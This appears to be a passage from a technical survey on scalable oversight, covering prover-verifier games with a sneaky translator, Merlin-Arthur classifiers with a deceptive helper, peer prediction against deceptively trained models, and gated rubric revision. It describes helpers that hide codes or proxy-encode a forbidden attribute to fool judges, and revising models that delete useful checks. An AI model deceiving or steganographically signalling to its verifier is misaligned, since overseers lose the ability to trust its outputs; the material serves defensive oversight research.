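Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of correctness by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a *translator*, rewrites the solution for a small verifier while keeping its answer. The translator also trains in a sneaky role. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the ordinary game.

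Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. The translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which happens on 43% of problems. In those cases, their reward penalises convincing translations less than unconvincing ones. A translation loses 2 points if the verifier gives it a below-average score, and fewer if the score is above average. The translator therefore still has some incentive to argue well for wrong answers, and the verifier has to catch them.

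### Can a deceptive helper expose hidden codes?

Helpers can give away an answer through their choice of evidence, as L2X did with the position of a single pixel. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a deceptive helper to prevent this. Merlin selects part of an input to help Arthur, the judge, classify it correctly, while Morgana selects part of it to mislead him. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection, and may answer "don't know".

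Suppose photographs of boats and of islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea when the photograph contains a boat and the sky when it contains an island. Arthur would learn the code and always be right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can then fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur has to stop trusting the code, and Merlin has to show something that only one kind of photograph contains.

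The guarantee concerns the *precision* of Merlin's evidence, which is the share of inputs containing the same evidence that belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, 0.5 means that the evidence is uninformative. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's evidence and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets him to name the wrong class, each taken from the class where it is higher. Then

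precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B]

B measures the imbalance between the classes and equals 1 when they are equally common. If both error rates are 5% and B, κ and α are all 1, the precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 6 instead, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.71.

The value of α reflects how well Morgana can find the evidence Merlin would use, compared with Merlin himself. A weak Morgana weakens the guarantee, just as the swap test becomes unreliable when the liar makes little effort.

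The other quantity, κ, accounts for an unusual kind of dataset. For example, a dataset might have 14 pictures in two classes. One class has six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures of a single fish each and one picture of six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit only the other two. Yet each particular fruit appears once in each class, so on its own it carries no information about the class. For this dataset, κ is 6.

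κ is hard to calculate for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assumed it was small and found that, on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound calculated under that assumption.

They also tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. Using census data, they trained a system to accept only men, let Merlin show Arthur a single attribute, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin conveyed sex indirectly by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex. Under a larger penalty it hid sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

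This method limits Merlin and Morgana to showing parts of the input. A helper that writes explanations can also make things up, so the guarantee doesn't apply to free text.

### Rewarding honest answers without labels

All of the tests above need questions with known answers. *Peer prediction* instead scores an answer by how well it predicts other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. For each pair of participants, a model that they call the expert predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing the other's:

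score of the source = log p(target's answer | source's answer) − log p(target's answer)

Their method adds up this score over all targets and experts. The score has the same form as a verdict shift in log-probability, with another participant's answer in place of the label. Suppose an expert gives a 0.4 probability that the target will answer 72, and raises it to 0.8 after reading the source's working. If the target does answer 72, the source scores log(0.8/0.4) = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

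No participant can expect to gain by lying if everybody else answers honestly, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives participants higher scores. This guarantee holds only if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, which is a demanding condition. Suppose most people overlook 2 × 7 in the arithmetic question and answer 120. An expert whose prior accounts for this mistake can treat one person's 72 as a sign that the question is a trap, and predict that many others will say 120. An expert whose prior is that everyone will agree will predict 72 for the others as well, and the honest 72 may score badly.

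Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version holds without a shared prior if the pools of participants and experts are large and come from the same varied population. Their theorems do not cover participants who collude. "Honest" here means reporting what one believes, so peer prediction can reward a mistake that everyone shares.

They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. Further training on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction restored most of the lost accuracy. Peer prediction used an expert with only 135 million parameters, yet it worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size ratio exceeded 100. However, only one of the four participants in the training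 experiment was instructed to deceive, so there were plenty of other answers to corroborate an honest one.

Qiu and colleagues scored answers rather than explanations. One could apply the idea to assistance by testing whether an explanation improves predictions of what people conclude without reading it. Praise for Answer A's "care and clarity" might persuade its reader, but it should do little to help predict an independent solver's answer.

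### Which criteria deserve the credit?

An effect label applies to a whole rubric, including any bad criteria, as with C2's two-part rubric for the arithmetic question. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how to divide the credit among the criteria when the rubric is a checklist and an answer must satisfy every check to pass.

They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Here, if an answer fails k checks, each of those checks receives 1/k of the responsibility for the rejection. This share counts as *catch credit* if the answer was flawed and as *false-fail blame* if it was correct. A check has a *unique catch* if it alone rejected a flawed answer. The calculation needs only a pass/fail label for each answer, so nobody has to rate individual checks.

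Asgari and colleagues tested this mainly on reports about security weaknesses in invented cloud-computing systems, 36 correct and 72 flawed. A model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports and rejected 98.6% of the flawed ones. The formulas from the opening section give it a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about +1.9, so it was extremely strict and not very good at telling correct reports from flawed ones. It would still be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed.

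The model then saw 36 labelled reports and revised the rubric once. The revised rubric passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and still rejected all the flawed ones that the original had rejected. A model can therefore learn better criteria from labels on outcomes, at least when the labels are reliable and the model sees correct reports that its rubric rejects.

Further review without labels undid much of this. The revised rubric had an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Claude Opus, asked to look for ambiguity and gaps, deleted this check in nearly every system. The share of reports caught for omitting an unforeseen weakness fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

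Asgari and colleagues therefore tested four *gates* that decide whether to accept a revision.

| Gate | What it requires | An example of its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Results on labelled examples must not get much worse | It accepted changes that cut the correct reports passed on other systems from 96% to 71% |
| Provenance | Checks from people or labels must stay, and new checks must not reject more than half of all reports | It let in harmful checks that rejected a minority of reports |
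| Shapley | Deletions must not lose a unique catch, and new checks must have no blame | It allowed the deletion of a check whose flaw had only one labelled example |
| Shapley and provenance | Both sets of conditions | It treated a rewritten check as new, and the correct reports passed fell from 75% to 58% |

The combined gate kept nine of ten series within five points of their starting quality. RAGTruth is a set of responses that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. On this set, unsupervised review had cut the pass rate for faithful responses from 71% to 48%, and the combined gate kept it at 71%. On human-labelled summaries, the gate recovered only about half of the loss. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, so the results may not hold for other model families.

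A gate of this kind protects whatever was learned from the labels, good or bad. If annotators preferred long answers, a check for length would earn catch credit and the gate would protect it. These gates therefore work best when the labels record something definite, such as whether a report contains an invented finding.

### A procedure for people who use effect labels

Anyone who trains or selects help by its effect on a judge can test it in four steps, with questions not used in training.

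1. *Hide the label from the helper.* This prevents direct copying. Hiding the candidate answers as well, as Rubric-ARM does, also stops the helper from naming the one it prefers. But a selection step that uses the label can still encode it, as the sixteen empty rubrics showed, so the test should use one unselected text per question. A helper that sees the answers can still pass on its own guess, which leakage probes and a comparison with its bare answer may reveal.

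2. *Report right and wrong cases separately.* The hit rate, the false acceptance rate, d' and c reveal a general push toward acceptance that overall accuracy can hide. For a checklist, catch credit and blame do the same for each check. Correct leaks will pass this step, since they also raise d'. The helper's natural mistakes also tend to fall on harder questions, so part of any difference between right and wrong cases may come from the questions themselves.

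3. *Run the swap test.* Using the same questions for both sides removes that problem. The test also exposes bare answers, because a judge that believes "the correct minimum is 72" on trust will believe the same sentence with 120. Its blind spot is a helper that lies badly now but may learn to lie well. It also needs more questions than most of the experiments here used. If the judge sides with the helper on 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a developer needs about 290 questions per side for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

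4. *Try the help on a judge that played no part in the labelling.* This catches tricks that work on only one judge, such as those that trained consultants seem to have learned. It misses weaknesses that judges share, so a judge from another model family, or a person, makes a better test than a sibling of the original. The new judge shouldn't be much stronger than the old one, because a judge that already knows the answers will hardly move, however good the help is.

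All four steps rely on the dataset's labels being correct, so none of them can detect a wrong label. Someone has to solve a sample of the questions without seeing the labels, preferably starting with those where help that seemed sound moved several judges away from the labelled answer.
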